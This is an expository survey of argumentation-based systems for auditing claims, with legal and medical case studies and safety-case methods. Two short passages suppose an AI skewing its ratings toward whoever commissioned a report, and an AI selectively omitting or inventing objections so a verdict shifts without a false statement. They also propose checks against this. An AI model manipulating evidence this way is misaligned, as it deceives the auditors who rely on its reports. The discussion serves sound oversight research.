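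All these corrections apply to one case at a time. Dejl, Williams and Toni point out in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) that correcting one verdict leaves the system's way of deciding unchanged, so it can repeat the mistake in the next case. Their system, ArgEval, addresses this with graphs that apply to many cases.

### Repairing an explanation when evidence arrives

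ARGUS turns a model's explanation into an argumentation framework and checks whether the argument for the model's answer is acceptable. If new evidence changes that argument's status, ARGUS looks for the set of edits with the lowest total penalty that restores the status the user specified. Xiao and Li prove that these repairs satisfy an adapted version of the AGM postulates, a standard set of conditions for changing beliefs rationally without giving up more than necessary.

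The difficulty depends on the semantics. The yes-or-no version of the problem asks whether some repair within a given cost would work.

| Required status | Complexity |
|---|---|
| accepted under grounded semantics | in P |
| accepted under preferred or stable semantics | NP-complete |
| in every stable extension | Σ₂-complete |

The problem in the last row is harder because a program has to find a repair and then rule out every stable extension that lacks the argument. For larger frameworks, ARGUS can restrict the search to arguments near the one in question or pass the problem to an answer set solver.

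Xiao and Li tested ARGUS on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, and on FEVER, which contains claims to check against Wikipedia. ARGUS scored 10.3% higher on faithfulness and 14.5% higher on contestability than the strongest earlier argumentation method, and it needed fewer edits than any competing method that can make repairs. These percentages are relative gains, so they don't show how faithful the explanations became. A 10.3% improvement could mean a rise from 0.30 to 0.33 or from 0.60 to 0.66.

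A successful repair can also be the wrong response to the evidence. Suppose the fish report relies on the sensor, and the auditor finds that the sensor was overdue for calibration. Deleting the calibration record, or adding an argument that attacks it, would make the report's conclusion acceptable again. But without evidence of a morning check, the right response is to withdraw the conclusion. A system that applied repairs automatically would keep its first answer regardless of new evidence. An auditor can instead treat a proposed repair as a list of claims to check, since they would have to be true for the conclusion to stand.

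### What the graph explains

An explanation is *faithful* if it shows how the system actually reached its answer. Freedman and colleagues contrast ArgLLM with step-by-step reasoning in prose, which Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 can misrepresent why a model gave its answer. In ArgLLM and ArgRAG, a fixed calculation on the graph alone determines the verdict, and anyone can repeat that calculation.

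This guarantee starts from the finished graph, so it does not cover how the model produced the arguments and ratings. ArgLLM prompts the model for a supporting argument and an attacking one for every claim, whatever the model would have answered. Suppose the model writes that the discharge killed the fish because a sensor read high ammonia. Someone could believe the claim for that reason, but it may not be what led the model to favour that answer. The model also gives no explanation for a rating such as 0.8.

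Versions that start from the model's confidence in the claim leave even more unexplained. In the full river case, the support for the claim is 0.744 and the attack on it is 0.6. If the model starts the claim at 0.9, DF-QuAD gives a final strength of 0.914. If it starts the claim at 0.1, the result is 0.230. The arguments are the same both times, so the verdict changes from "true" to "false" only because of an unexplained starting number. Starting from a model's confidence was also the more valuable of the two features that Han and colleagues removed from Qnt-Arg, so some of the gain in accuracy came from the least explanatory part of the graph.

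Cakar and Kristensson argue that auditors should check a model's stated argument without worrying about the process that produced it. Nobody can observe the neural processes behind a colleague's judgement either, they reason, and society manages by evaluating the arguments and evidence that people present. Their system lets users supply a file of facts, which can attack a model's arguments but cannot be attacked in return.

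They are right if the question is what killed the fish. If the sensor log, the calibration record and the witness's statement all hold up, it doesn't matter how the model came to write about them. But an auditor who accepts the model's ratings, or its choice of which objections to mention, is relying on the model as well as on its argument. A model that favoured whoever commissioned the report could rate the witness at 0.6 when the client was the residents and 0.8 when it was the factory. Neither graph would show why the ratings differed, and each verdict would follow from its ratings. The auditor could detect this by running the same documents through the system twice, changing only the client's name, and comparing the ratings.

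## What have systems used in law shown?

In the systems described so far, a language model usually wrote the arguments or extracted them from documents. Systems used in law have a longer record, mostly with rules and arguments that people wrote. One has advised the Dutch public since 2019.

### Exceptions, priorities and burdens of proof

Legislators tend to write a general rule first and add exceptions later, and a defeasible logic represents them in much the same way. Sartor's *Argumentation in AI and law* gives the rule that an intentional killing is murder unless someone can establish a justification. A person encoding the statute in a deductive system must revise every affected rule whenever an exception appears, but with defeasible rules that person only has to add the exception. The formal version then keeps the structure of the statute, so a lawyer can compare the two.

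Law also supplies priorities between conflicting rules. Bench-Capon, Atkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Models of Legal Argument*, list three principles: prefer the higher authority (a national statute over a local by-law), the more specific law, and the more recent one. These principles can conflict, as when a recent general law contradicts an older specific one. Lawyers at least start from an agreed list, but there is no enacted ranking of empirical sources such as river sensors and witnesses.

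Courts must reach a verdict even when the evidence is balanced, so the law determines in advance which side loses in that case. The *burden of production* is the duty to offer evidence on a point, and the *burden of persuasion* is the duty to convince the court of it. In a manslaughter case, the prosecution has both burdens for the killing and the intent. A defendant who claims self-defence usually has to produce some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then persuade the court that the killing was not self-defence. Civil law often differs. Under Dutch and Italian law, someone who wants to escape a contract because he was insane when he accepted it must both produce evidence of his insanity and persuade the court of it, so he loses if the evidence is balanced.

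In an argumentation framework, a party meets the burden of persuasion if its claim is skeptically accepted on the final evidence. An undecided claim therefore counts against the party with the burden. In the full river case, the sensor reading and the witness leave undecided whether the discharge killed the fish. The factory wins if the regulator has to prove that the discharge killed them, and loses if the factory has to prove that it did not. An auditor who reports "undecided" should therefore also state who has to prove what.

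The required strength of proof varies too. Carneades, a research system by Tom Gordon and colleagues, lets an audience give each argument a weight and set three thresholds, α, β and γ. An argument is applicable if its premises hold and none of its exceptions does. A claim then meets the standard of

- *preponderance of the evidence* if an applicable argument for it outweighs every applicable argument against it;
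- *clear and convincing evidence* if, in addition, that argument's weight exceeds α and its lead over the strongest opposing argument exceeds β;
- *beyond reasonable doubt* if, in addition, the strongest opposing argument weighs less than γ.

If the sensor reading weighs 0.8 and the witness 0.6, the claim against the factory meets the first standard. With α at 0.7 and β at 0.3, it fails the second, because the sensor reading outweighs the witness by only 0.2. An auditor could use the first standard to decide whether to order another water test and the second to decide whether to close the outfall. The weights still need justification, as base strengths do.

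### The Dutch police's fraud tool

According to *Estimating Stability for Efficient Argument-based Inquiry* by Odekerken, Borg and Bex, the Dutch police receive 40,000 reports a year of online trade fraud, such as web shops that take money and send nothing. The original web form often failed to collect important facts, so analysts had to contact people again. The police and Utrecht University therefore developed a tool that asks for the missing facts and advises people whether to file a report.

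The tool is in routine use. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register, in *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud*, gives its starting date as September 2019 and its status as "in use", in an entry last changed in November 2025. The entry describes the method as "argument logic" and refers to a doctoral thesis for the details. That thesis, by Odekerken (2024), *Arguing with incomplete information*, confirms that the tool uses structured argumentation, in the form of ASPIC+ with grounded semantics. It works as follows:

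1. The citizen describes what happened in ordinary Dutch.
2. The program searches the text for fixed patterns of words that indicate facts, such as "the complainant paid". The citizen corrects any mistakes.
3. The program treats these facts as certain and applies 43 defeasible rules. The resulting arguments concern seven possible outcomes, such as accepting the complaint, treating it as a civil matter or consulting a human expert.
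4. If another answer could still change the outcome, the program asks a question. Otherwise it gives its advice.

The most general rule comes from the article of the Dutch Criminal Code that defines fraud. More specific rules connect legal terms such as "deceptive tricks" to things a citizen can report, such as a fake tracking code. The tool has no strict rules. According to *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information* (Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2025), this makes the rules easier for police employees to write and adapt, because strict rules take expertise to get right.

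The developers found the rules for fraud fairly easy to write, but had trouble with counterarguments. For example, the police want buyers to wait at least five days after the promised delivery date before reporting a fraud. The developers later added rules for attempted fraud, in which the buyer becomes suspicious in time and does not pay. It was hard to decide whether too short a wait also counts against a complaint of attempted fraud. The developers began asking the police experts for verdicts on different sets of facts, and built a display of how each added fact changed the results. An auditor could test a formalization in the same way by asking a biologist for verdicts on several versions of the river case.

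### When no further answer can change the verdict

The program stops asking about a claim when the claim is *stable*, which means that it would keep its present status whatever consistent set of further answers the citizen gave. A simplified rule from Odekerken and colleagues shows how this works. If a buyer paid, received nothing, waited long enough and was not dealing with a trusted shop, the buyer is usually a victim of fraud. Suppose somebody reports that nothing has arrived after three months. With this rule alone, the possibilities are:

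| Further answers so far | Is the fraud claim accepted? | Could more answers change this? |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | yes, if the buyer paid and the shop is not trusted |
| the buyer did not pay | no | no |
| the buyer paid | no | yes, if the shop is not trusted |
| the buyer paid, and the shop is not trusted | yes | no |

A question is *relevant* if its answer could help make the claim stable. Once the buyer says she did not pay, the question about the shop is no longer relevant, so the program doesn't ask it.

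The full tool has 15 such questions. Each can be answered "yes", answered "no" or not yet answered, which gives 3¹⁵ combinations, or about 14.3 million. Excluding combinations with contradictory answers leaves 5,443,200. Deciding stability is coNP-complete, and deciding relevance is Σ₂-complete.

The tool therefore approximates stability. Any claim it reports as stable is stable, but it may miss some stable claims and ask an unnecessary question. The approximation took an average of 1.7 milliseconds on 160,000 randomly generated sets of facts. The tool also approximates relevance. Odekerken found that this works well for the fraud rules, but did not test its accuracy on other rules. Odekerken and colleagues have since published exact methods for both problems, and these are fast enough for online use with the police's rules.

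### How well the advice holds up

By the time of the thesis, people had used the tool more than 300,000 times. Analysts who assessed the submitted complaints agreed with the tool's advice in about 85% of cases, and typically made their decisions independently of it. Some disagreements arose because the police had learned more by the time the analysts assessed the complaint, for example that a shop was fraudulent. In a poll shown immediately after use, people rated the tool 4.3 out of 5 on average.

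The 85% agreement rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because it covers only complaints that people submitted. Someone who was wrongly advised not to file, and followed that advice, submitted no complaint for an analyst to check. The figure also combines all kinds of advice. If analysts accepted 85% of the submitted complaints, a program that always advised people to file would also agree with them 85% of the time.

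The police limit the harm from bad advice by letting people file a report whatever the tool recommends, and by processing every report. They also asked TNO, a Dutch research organization, to study whether people could understand and use the tool, and followed TNO's recommendations on language and design. However, the impact assessment field in the tool's Algorithm Register entry is blank.

The police have also implemented a program that helps analysts classify suspicious web shops. It comes closer to weighing evidence, because software collects the facts and can get them wrong. If the software finds a trustmark logo on a site and the trustmark company has no record of the shop, the program builds an argument that the logo is fake. An analyst who sees that the image is not a trustmark logo can enter this observation, which defeats the argument. The program then compares the shop with earlier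 ones. If the shop looks at least as bad as one that analysts classified as fraudulent, the program gives it the same classification, subject to an analyst's check. Odekerken's overview in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2024) also describes a to-do list for officers and an assistant, still at the design stage, for identifying types of crime.

### Catala: statutes as programs

Catala is a programming language for laws that specify a calculation, such as tax and benefit rules. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) based it on prioritized default logic, in which a stronger default can override a weaker one.

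Their main example is section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts part of the gain when people sell their main home. The general limit is $250,000. An exception raises it to $500,000 for a couple filing a joint return if either spouse meets the ownership requirement, both meet the requirement to have lived there, and neither has used the exemption for another sale in the past two years. As defaults, the two provisions are

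- General: sale : limit is $250,000 / limit is $250,000
- Joint: sale ∧ joint conditions met : limit is $500,000 / limit is $500,000

with Joint ranked above General. If a qualifying couple makes a gain of $400,000, both prerequisites hold, but the Joint default prevails and the whole gain is exempt. If only one of them has lived in the house for long enough, the Joint default does not apply. Another provision then adds up the limits that the two would have had if unmarried, which comes to $250,000, and the remaining $150,000 is taxable.

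Now suppose that a new exception set the limit at $300,000 for homes that the owners had partly rented out, and that a couple met the conditions for both exceptions. If the law ranks the exceptions, the programmers can record that ranking. If it doesn't, default logic gives two extensions with different limits, but a tax office can send only one bill. A Catala program stops and reports the conflict, so a lawyer has to find out which exception prevails. An auditing program could treat an unresolved conflict in the same way when someone needs a single answer.

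Merigoux and colleagues used a proof assistant to verify the main steps that turn Catala code into an ordinary program. The proof does not cover whether the code matches the statute. Lawyers and programmers check this together, with each piece of code beside the legal text it represents.

Comparison with the legal text can still expose errors in other software. While testing Catala on French family benefits, Merigoux and colleagues found a bug in the official implementation. Benefits law suits this kind of check because it is meant to set the amount due to each family. If two programs give different amounts for the same family, at least one is wrong, and lawyers can consult the text to find out which. Two auditors who disagreed about the fish would have no such text to consult.

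Catala is still a research project. Its developers at Inria, a French national research institute, call the compiler "yet unstable" on its package page. The Catala guide recommends the language to agencies that run taxes or social benefits and advises caution about automating other areas of law. Neither source names an agency that uses Catala, so its use in official decisions remains unconfirmed.

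Agencies don't need a defeasible logic to automate such rules. Sartor notes that deductive systems already work well in taxation and social security, which have many uncontroversial rules. Catala's main advantage over them is that lawyers can check the code against the statute more easily.

### Arguing from past cases

Other programs used in law compare a dispute with precedents. HYPO, which Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built in the 1980s, covers American trade secret disputes. It describes cases along 13 dimensions, such as how well the owner protected the secret, and constructs an argument in three steps: one side cites a precedent, the other responds, and the first side replies.

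Bench-Capon and colleagues illustrate this with a company that had disclosed its information to outsiders and in negotiations. For the defendant, HYPO cites a precedent in which a company had done the same and lost. For the company, HYPO responds that this company, unlike the earlier one, took security measures. It also cites a second precedent, in which a company won despite disclosing its information in negotiations. For the defendant, HYPO then replies that the second precedent involved a different kind of information. HYPO leaves the user to decide who has the better case.

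CATO, the 1990s successor to HYPO, helped law students distinguish cases. Both systems were research prototypes. Vincent Aleven and Ashley replaced HYPO's dimensions with *factors*, each of which favours one side, and arranged them in a hierarchy. If a precedent has a factor that the new case lacks, CATO can generate an argument that the difference doesn't matter because another factor serves the same purpose. ANGELIC, a later research method from the University of Liverpool for designing such systems, also uses a hierarchy of factors, with explicit conditions for accepting each one.

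IBP, another prototype in the same line, predicts who will win a trade-secret case. It divides the case into issues, such as whether the owner kept the information secret, and predicts the winner of each. If the factors on an issue favor different sides, it looks for precedents that share them and tries to explain away those that went against the majority. IBP predicted 92% of outcomes correctly and outperformed 11 other methods, but people had identified the factors in each case. When a program called SMILE extracted the factors from written descriptions, accuracy fell to 64%.

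The difference of 28 percentage points came from extracting facts from the text, before IBP applied any precedent. SMILE dates from the 2000s, and current language models would probably lose less accuracy at this step. People extracted the facts for the 92% result, so it does not measure the accuracy of fully automated legal reasoning. Both figures also measure agreement with courts, which can be wrong about what happened.

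### From legal rules to evidence

The same division of work runs through most of these systems:

| System | Source of the rules | Source of the facts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police fraud tool | the law, police experts and researchers | the citizen, who corrects what software extracts | routine use |
| Web-shop classifier | developers and past decisions | software, which analysts can overrule | implemented at the police |
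| Catala | lawyers and programmers | whoever runs the program | research project |
| HYPO and CATO | researchers and precedents | people | research prototypes |
| IBP | researchers and precedents | people, or SMILE | research prototype |

Systems used in law are weak evidence that a formalism can audit an AI's claims about the world. The general limit on the gain a seller can exclude from income when selling a home is $250,000 because Congress enacted it, but biologists have to establish whether high ammonia normally explains dead fish. A program that applies the ammonia rule perfectly will still be wrong if the rule is false.

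The fraud tool also treats the citizen's answers as certain, which avoids the hardest part of an audit. No argument can attack "I paid", and the tool never weighs a buyer's word against a seller's. This is reasonable for a first interview because the police assess the complaint afterwards, but an auditor should not treat an AI's statements as certain.

Stability transfers better to auditing, because an auditor also has to decide what to investigate next and when to stop. Suppose the auditor has the high reading and the overdue calibration, but doesn't yet know whether the sensor passed a check that morning or whether a witness saw dead fish the day before the discharge. Suppose also that nobody ranks the reading above the witness. A sighting of dead fish that day would be enough to rule out accepting the claim against the factory, and so would the lack of a sensor check. Either answer could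 therefore make the other inquiry unnecessary, so it makes sense to start with the one that needs fewer resources.

But a claim is stable only relative to the questions on the list. If nobody has thought to ask about a farm upstream, the program may report that no answer can change the verdict, even though a visit to the farm would. The police could develop their questions from thousands of similar complaints, but an auditor may see only one river like this.

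## What have systems used in medicine shown?

Medicine resembles the river case more than law does, because a rule in a clinical guideline is sound only if patients treated according to it do better.

Researchers have applied defeasible reasoning to two medical problems. The first is that many patients have several diseases, but most guidelines cover only one. Fraccaro, Arguello Casteleiro and colleagues (2015), in *Adoption of Clinical Decision Support in Multimorbidity*, list conflicting guidelines among the difficulties these patients face. Scherer and Burgers, in *Is ‘too much medicine’ a guideline‐driven phenomenon?*, conclude that single-disease guidelines contribute to overtreatment. The second is that clinical trials can produce conflicting evidence about which treatment is better.

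### A drug, a second condition and a scan

A webinar from Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, used the example of a patient with high blood pressure and emphysema. High blood pressure is a reason to prescribe a diuretic and a reason to prescribe a beta blocker, but emphysema is a reason not to prescribe the beta blocker.

Suppose the doctor will prescribe only one drug, so the arguments for the two drugs attack each other. Suppose also that a reason against a drug outranks a reason for it, so the emphysema argument defeats the beta blocker argument and not the reverse. Then a new scan shows no emphysema.

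| Arguments entered | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|
| Diuretic, Beta blocker | empty | {Diuretic} and {Beta blocker} |
| the same, with Emphysema | {Emphysema, Diuretic} | {Emphysema, Diuretic} |
| the same, with Emphysema and Scan | {Scan} | {Scan, Diuretic} and {Scan, Beta blocker} |

The scan makes the beta blocker an option again, but gives no reason to prefer it to the diuretic. It also undermines the premise that the patient has emphysema, so any other advice that relied on that premise fails too. Evidence that this patient tolerates beta blockers despite emphysema would undercut only the objection to the drug.

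The ranking also matters because, without it, the emphysema and beta blocker arguments would defeat each other. Before the scan, there would then be two preferred extensions, one containing the beta blocker argument, and a program would list the beta blocker, which the patient should not have, as one of two acceptable plans.

### Conflicting guidelines in a Serbian hospital

Domínguez, Prociuk and colleagues (2023), in *ROAD2H*, built a system with this feature. It uses assumption-based argumentation to apply the international guideline for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) to patients who also have heart or kidney disease, and works inside a commercial record system used in Serbia. For mild COPD, the guideline offers two kinds of inhaler, one of which contains a beta-agonist. Beta-agonists can disturb the heart's rhythm, so they carry a warning for patients with heart disease.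 In ROAD2H, the recommendation and the warning attack each other. This gives two extensions, one with the beta-agonist and one with the other inhaler and the warning. The system shows each to the doctor as a care plan.

Five lung specialists each worked through 20 simulated cases, which produced 99 usable records. They agreed with the system's severity grade in 97% of cases and accepted one of its suggested drug treatments in 98%. But they chose its first suggestion in only 31.3% of cases, its second in 33.3%, and its third or fourth in 33.3%.

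The system then built care plans around the treatment the specialist had selected. In 72% of cases the specialists chose the plan at the top of the screen, although the plans were in no particular order. In the published example, the top plan contained the drug the doctor had already ticked, a beta-agonist for a patient with heart disease. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect the doctors' own earlier choices. The argumentation method can rank plans by patients' preferences and goals, but the record system's vendor left out the ranking to keep the screen simple.

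CONSULT is a mobile app for stroke survivors. According to Kökciyan, Chapman and colleagues, it also combines several sources (wellness sensors, health records and guidelines) and uses argumentation to track where data came from and to resolve conflicts. Drake, Chapman and colleagues ran a pilot study of its usability in everyday life, and CONSULT's *Participant Information sheet* (2023) describes a study of feasibility and acceptance. These are reasonable things to study early, but the results would not show whether the advice was medically sound.

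### Trials that disagree

In *Aggregating evidence about the positive and negative effects of treatments*, Hunter and Williams (2012) use trial results to construct arguments that one treatment is superior or equivalent to another, then evaluate those arguments. The method is meant for trials that report several kinds of outcome.

Suppose one trial finds that drug X prevents more heart attacks than drug Y, and another finds that Y has fewer side effects. Each result supports an argument for a different drug, and the arguments rebut each other. Pooling the results would not settle which drug to choose, because the trials measured different things. The choice depends on how many extra side effects are worth accepting to avoid one heart attack, and patients may disagree about that. An objection that the first trial lost track of half its patients would undercut the argument for X without showing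 that Y is better.

An auditor could run such a method several times with different preferences between outcomes to check whether a conclusion depends only on the trials. If the conclusion changes between runs, it also depends on whose preferences the program used.

### Advice for cancer clinics and team meetings

A group at Cancer Research UK developed a simpler approach in which arguments support or oppose treatment options rather than attack one another. Patkar, Hurt and colleagues tested it on the first assessment of patients with suspected breast cancer in *Evidence-based guidelines and decision support services* (2006). Their program, TADS, contained 125 arguments and facts from guidelines and advised on four decisions, such as which scan to order. Each of 24 clinicians made these decisions for five invented patients with the program's advice and for five without it.

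Without advice, 60 of 120 assessments departed from the recommended care at least once; with advice, 16 of 120 did. Potentially critical departures fell from 16 to one. A panel of four consultants had set the standard for recommended care, and TADS reproduced the panel's decisions in all 15 test cases, so a clinician who always followed TADS would have had a perfect score. The experiment is good evidence that clinicians take such advice, but it could not have detected an error that TADS and the panel shared.

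At the Royal Free Hospital in London, breast cancer specialists used a related program called MATE in the meetings where they agree on each patient's treatment. Patkar, Acosta and colleagues (2012) report in *Using computerised decision support to improve compliance of cancer multidisciplinary meetings* that 97% of MATE's recommendations followed guidelines, compared with 93.2% of the team's, in a sample of 984. MATE also found 61% more patients who might be eligible for clinical trials than the team did. The second result is more informative, because a program built from guidelines should follow them, whereas a team can confirm that it missed a trial. The specialists may also have had good reasons to depart from the guidelines in some cases, such as a patient's other illnesses.

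Later programs came from Deontics, a company that grew out of research at Cancer Research UK, Oxford and University College London. Khattak, Ruta and colleagues tested one on 287 past patients and then on 416 patients in a prospective study (*Artificial intelligence‐driven streamlining of prostate cancer multidisciplinary team recommendations*, 2025). For the past patients, the program's recommendations matched those of a panel of clinicians 92% of the time. In the prospective study, they matched the team's decisions in 85.6% of the 355 comparable cases. A decision tree identified 93 patients whose cases could have skipped the team meeting, and for 97.8% of them the program's recommendation matched the team's. The Health Research Authority's *PROSAIC-DS* summary of the project calls the program feasible and safe, but says the research was inconclusive about whether the program made teams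 follow best practice more closely.

Khanbhai, Patkar and colleagues (2024), in *Breast Cancer Decision Support*, compared a Deontics program with Watson for Oncology, a machine-learning system that IBM discontinued in 2021. A panel of surgeons and oncologists agreed with Deontics on 98% of 208 past breast cancer patients and with Watson on 92% of a slightly larger group. Among 165 patients with routine cases, the panel agreed with Deontics on 98.8% and with Watson on 78.8%.

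The two figures for Watson cannot be based on the same standard, because the lower one means 35 disagreements among the routine cases alone, while the higher one means only 16 among all 213 patients. The panel had revised its decisions in 2023, and Deontics used guidelines from that year, whereas Watson's advice dated from 2020. The panel members also knew what both programs had suggested, and one of the study's authors is Deontics' chief medical officer. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that rules beat machine learning, and it doesn't show how current language models would perform.

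### ArgEval

In these systems, people wrote the rules. ArgEval, by Dejl, Williams and Toni, has a language model write them from guidance documents, once for all patients. They tested it on glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using four clinical guidelines. It works as follows:

1. A model reads the guidelines and lists the treatment options. It found 179, and the researchers kept nine common ones that were not combinations.
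2. For each option, a model writes arguments for and against recommending it. Each argument has a base strength and a condition that says which patients it applies to, such as "aged 65 or over".
3. For a particular patient, a model extracts the relevant facts from the case description. A program then deletes every argument whose condition fails and calculates the option's final strength with DF-QuAD.

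In one case, an 85-year-old man has a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. Two arguments for surgery, each with a strength of 0.8, apply only if surgeons can remove the tumour safely. They can't, so the program deletes both. Two arguments against surgery remain, one based on the tumour involving a critical part of the brain (strength 0.88) and the other on the man's age (0.7). Their combined strength is 1 − 0.12 × 0.3 = 0.964, which lowers the strength of the claim that surgery is recommended from 0.5 to 0.02.

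The test used 360 invented patients, covering every combination of four ages, three results for a tumour marker, five levels of general fitness, three tumour locations and two sexes. For each patient, an algorithm reviewed by an oncologist labelled each of the nine treatments "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended", which gave 3,240 labels. Dejl, Williams and Toni compared ArgEval with a model that rated each treatment directly, and with a version of ArgLLM that builds a new graph for every patient and treatment. They gave both baselines the guidelines too. The ranking score in the table measures how closely each method's order of treatments matches the labels, and a perfect score is 1.

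| Model | Method | Labels matched | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | direct rating | 87.75% | 0.958 |
| gpt-oss-20b | ArgLLM, four versions | 84.29% to 86.76% | 0.963 to 0.974 |
| gpt-oss-20b | ArgEval, eight versions | 44.32% to 84.85% | 0.851 to 0.965 |
| Qwen3-30B | direct rating | 86.30% | 0.953 |
| Qwen3-30B | ArgLLM, four versions | 82.16% to 86.17% | 0.974 to 0.982 |
| Qwen3-30B | ArgEval, eight versions | 62.84% to 88.18% | 0.896 to 0.978 |

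The best version of ArgEval matched the most labels overall, but the worst matched fewer than half, and a hospital would have to know in advance which version to use. The poor results mostly came from versions in which the model also chose the claim's starting strength. ArgEval's clearest advantage is that its best version generated about a quarter as much text as direct rating with the same model, because once the graphs exist, the model only has to extract facts.

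The label measure is also lenient. A strength from 0.5 to 1 matches "recommended", 0.25 to 0.75 matches "maybe" and 0 to 0.5 matches "not recommended". A program that gave every treatment exactly 0.5 would match all 3,240 labels, even though it would rank no treatment above another.

### Correcting the rule instead of the case

Each of ArgEval's graphs applies to many patients, so a clinician who corrects a graph for one patient also changes the advice for others. Dejl, Williams and Toni demonstrated this on a version that had matched 80.09% of the labels. That version had rated surgery and a long course of radiotherapy at 0.51 each for the 85-year-old, both higher than a drug recommended in the labels.

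The error about surgery arose because the model did not treat a tumour in the thalamus as unsafe to remove. The researchers added this point to the description of the fact the model had to extract, and the rating for surgery fell to 0.02. For radiotherapy, they lowered the strengths of four supporting arguments to 0.75 and raised those of two opposing arguments to 0.97 and 0.9. With both corrections, the share of matched labels across all patients rose to 87.84%, and the ranking score rose from 0.965 to 0.978.

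The correction about surgery is a convincing example because a clinician can state it in a sentence and check it against medical knowledge. But its effect on the total depends on the patients invented for the test, a third of whom had tumours in the thalamus.

The change to radiotherapy is less convincing. By DF-QuAD's formula, it moved the rating from about 0.515 to 0.4995, just enough to turn a wrong label into a right one. All four supporting arguments were that the long course suits patients in good general health, so DF-QuAD probably counted one reason several times. A clinician could have merged them or limited them to younger patients, and the graph would then have shown why the advice changed. A mistaken correction would spread in the same way, so a hospital should rerun a set of earlier cases before accepting any correction.

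### Agreement, correctness and use in hospitals

| System | What the test compared it with | Furthest stage reported |
|---|---|---|
| TADS | an expert panel | experiment with invented patients |
| MATE | guidelines | routine use at one hospital in 2012 |
| ROAD2H | the choices of the doctors using it | prototype in a hospital's record system |
| CONSULT | none (usability) | pilot |
| Deontics, prostate | an expert panel and team decisions | prospective study |
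| Deontics, breast | an expert panel | study of past patients |
| ArgEval | rules reviewed by an oncologist | research prototype |

None of these studies reported whether patients lived longer or had fewer complications. Patkar and colleagues said in 2012 that these outcomes still needed rigorous evaluation. Agreement with clinicians is a weaker test because clinicians disagree with one another. In the comparison with Watson, the panel agreed with the hospital team's original decisions for 88% of the patients, so no program could have agreed fully with both. Guidelines based on good trials are a better standard, but a program can follow a guideline perfectly and still give bad advice to a patient unlike those in the trials.

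Practical problems limited adoption. Domínguez and colleagues found that encoding even parts of the COPD guideline took experienced clinicians and engineers a lot of time. In the test, doctors had to type in some of the simulated patients' data because the record system did not contain it, and the pandemic prevented a planned trial in a live clinic. Khanbhai and colleagues suggest that few hospitals in Britain have shortened their cancer meetings because clinicians lack the time to decide beforehand which patients do not need to be discussed. At the end of 2024, Guy's Cancer Centre in London was planning to use the Deontics program for this in all its breast and prostate cancer meetings.

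ArgEval removes most of the work of writing rules, but a clinician still has to check the arguments, their conditions and their strengths for every treatment. Checking them once for all patients takes less time than checking a new graph for each patient, and the time saved may help adoption more than a few extra points of accuracy would.

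## How can an audit find objections missing from the argument?

The Dutch police's program can detect when no further answer would change its advice, but only for the questions on its list. Every semantics has the same limit because it evaluates only the arguments it receives. In the river case, omitting one objection or adding a baseless one is enough to change the verdict.

D is a witness's report of seeing dead fish the day before the discharge. If nobody enters D, grounded semantics accepts the sensor reading (A) instead of leaving it undecided, and the program cannot detect that D is missing.

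Suppose someone adds an argument X that an employee tampered with the sensor. There is no evidence for X, but the program accepts it because nobody has entered an argument against it. X undercuts A, so the program rejects A. If D is also in the graph, X breaks the deadlock in D's favour, and the program accepts that the discharge did not kill the fish.

An AI that selects the evidence could exploit either weakness without stating anything false. It could leave out the witness, or it could enter a possible fault as an objection. An audit therefore needs a search for objections and a test for admitting them. Safety engineers and researchers who study how people can supervise AI have different methods for this.

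### Defeaters in safety cases

An *assurance case*, or safety case, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system such as an aircraft or a reactor will be safe in a particular setting. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) use aircraft accidents to explain why missing objections matter so much in these arguments. They report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements, and they trace the failures to an earlier step, in which engineers check that the requirements cover every hazard. Before the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, for example, the engineers had not dealt with a possible fault in a single sensor.

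Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby developed, records objections inside the case. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, use the word *defeater* for any recorded doubt about a claim, a step or a piece of evidence, whether or not it turns out to be right. A defeater goes through three stages:

1. A reviewer attaches it to part of the case. It can be as vague as "I think there's something missing here". The claim it affects immediately becomes "unsupported", and so does every claim that depends on that one.
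2. Someone investigates and records the findings as a smaller case beneath the defeater.
3. If the findings confirm the defeater, the engineers change the argument or the system, or explain why they can tolerate the remaining risk. If the findings refute it, the original claim recovers, and the defeater stays in the file for later reviewers who have the same doubt.

A defeater can have a defeater of its own, but reinstatement is harder than in Dung's semantics. An ordinary defeater, even a confirmed one, makes its target unsupported rather than false, and an unsupported defeater still blocks the claim above it. In the river case, the morning check (C) would cast doubt on the overdue calibration (B) without restoring A. To restore A, the auditor would have to establish an *exact defeater*, which asserts the direct opposite of its target. For "the sensor was unreliable", that is "the sensor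 was reliable", which the record of the morning check might establish.

The method also helps reviewers find missing objections. When engineers divide a claim into parts, they add a *side-claim* that the parts cover everything, which reviewers can then challenge. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an electrician who argues that a new light works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all in order. A reviewer challenges the side-claim because all three might work today and fail next month. Evidence that the bulb is a long-lasting LED answers this objection for the bulb, but nobody has investigated the switch or the wiring, so the top claim remains unsupported. The engineers then extend the case to cover future failures. An auditor of the fish report could likewise list the possible causes of death that the report considers, add the side-claim that there are no others, and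 ask a biologist to challenge it.

*Eliminative argumentation* builds the whole case this way. The engineers assert that the system is unsafe, then try to refute every reason it might be. For the river, the auditor would start from "something other than the discharge killed the fish" and try to rule out disease, warm water and the farm upstream. This encourages people to think of objections, but the result still depends on the list being complete. Bloomfield and colleagues leave the systematic search for defeaters to separate work and compare it to hazard analysis, which they say can never be declared perfect.

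### Why these engineers want more than defeasible support

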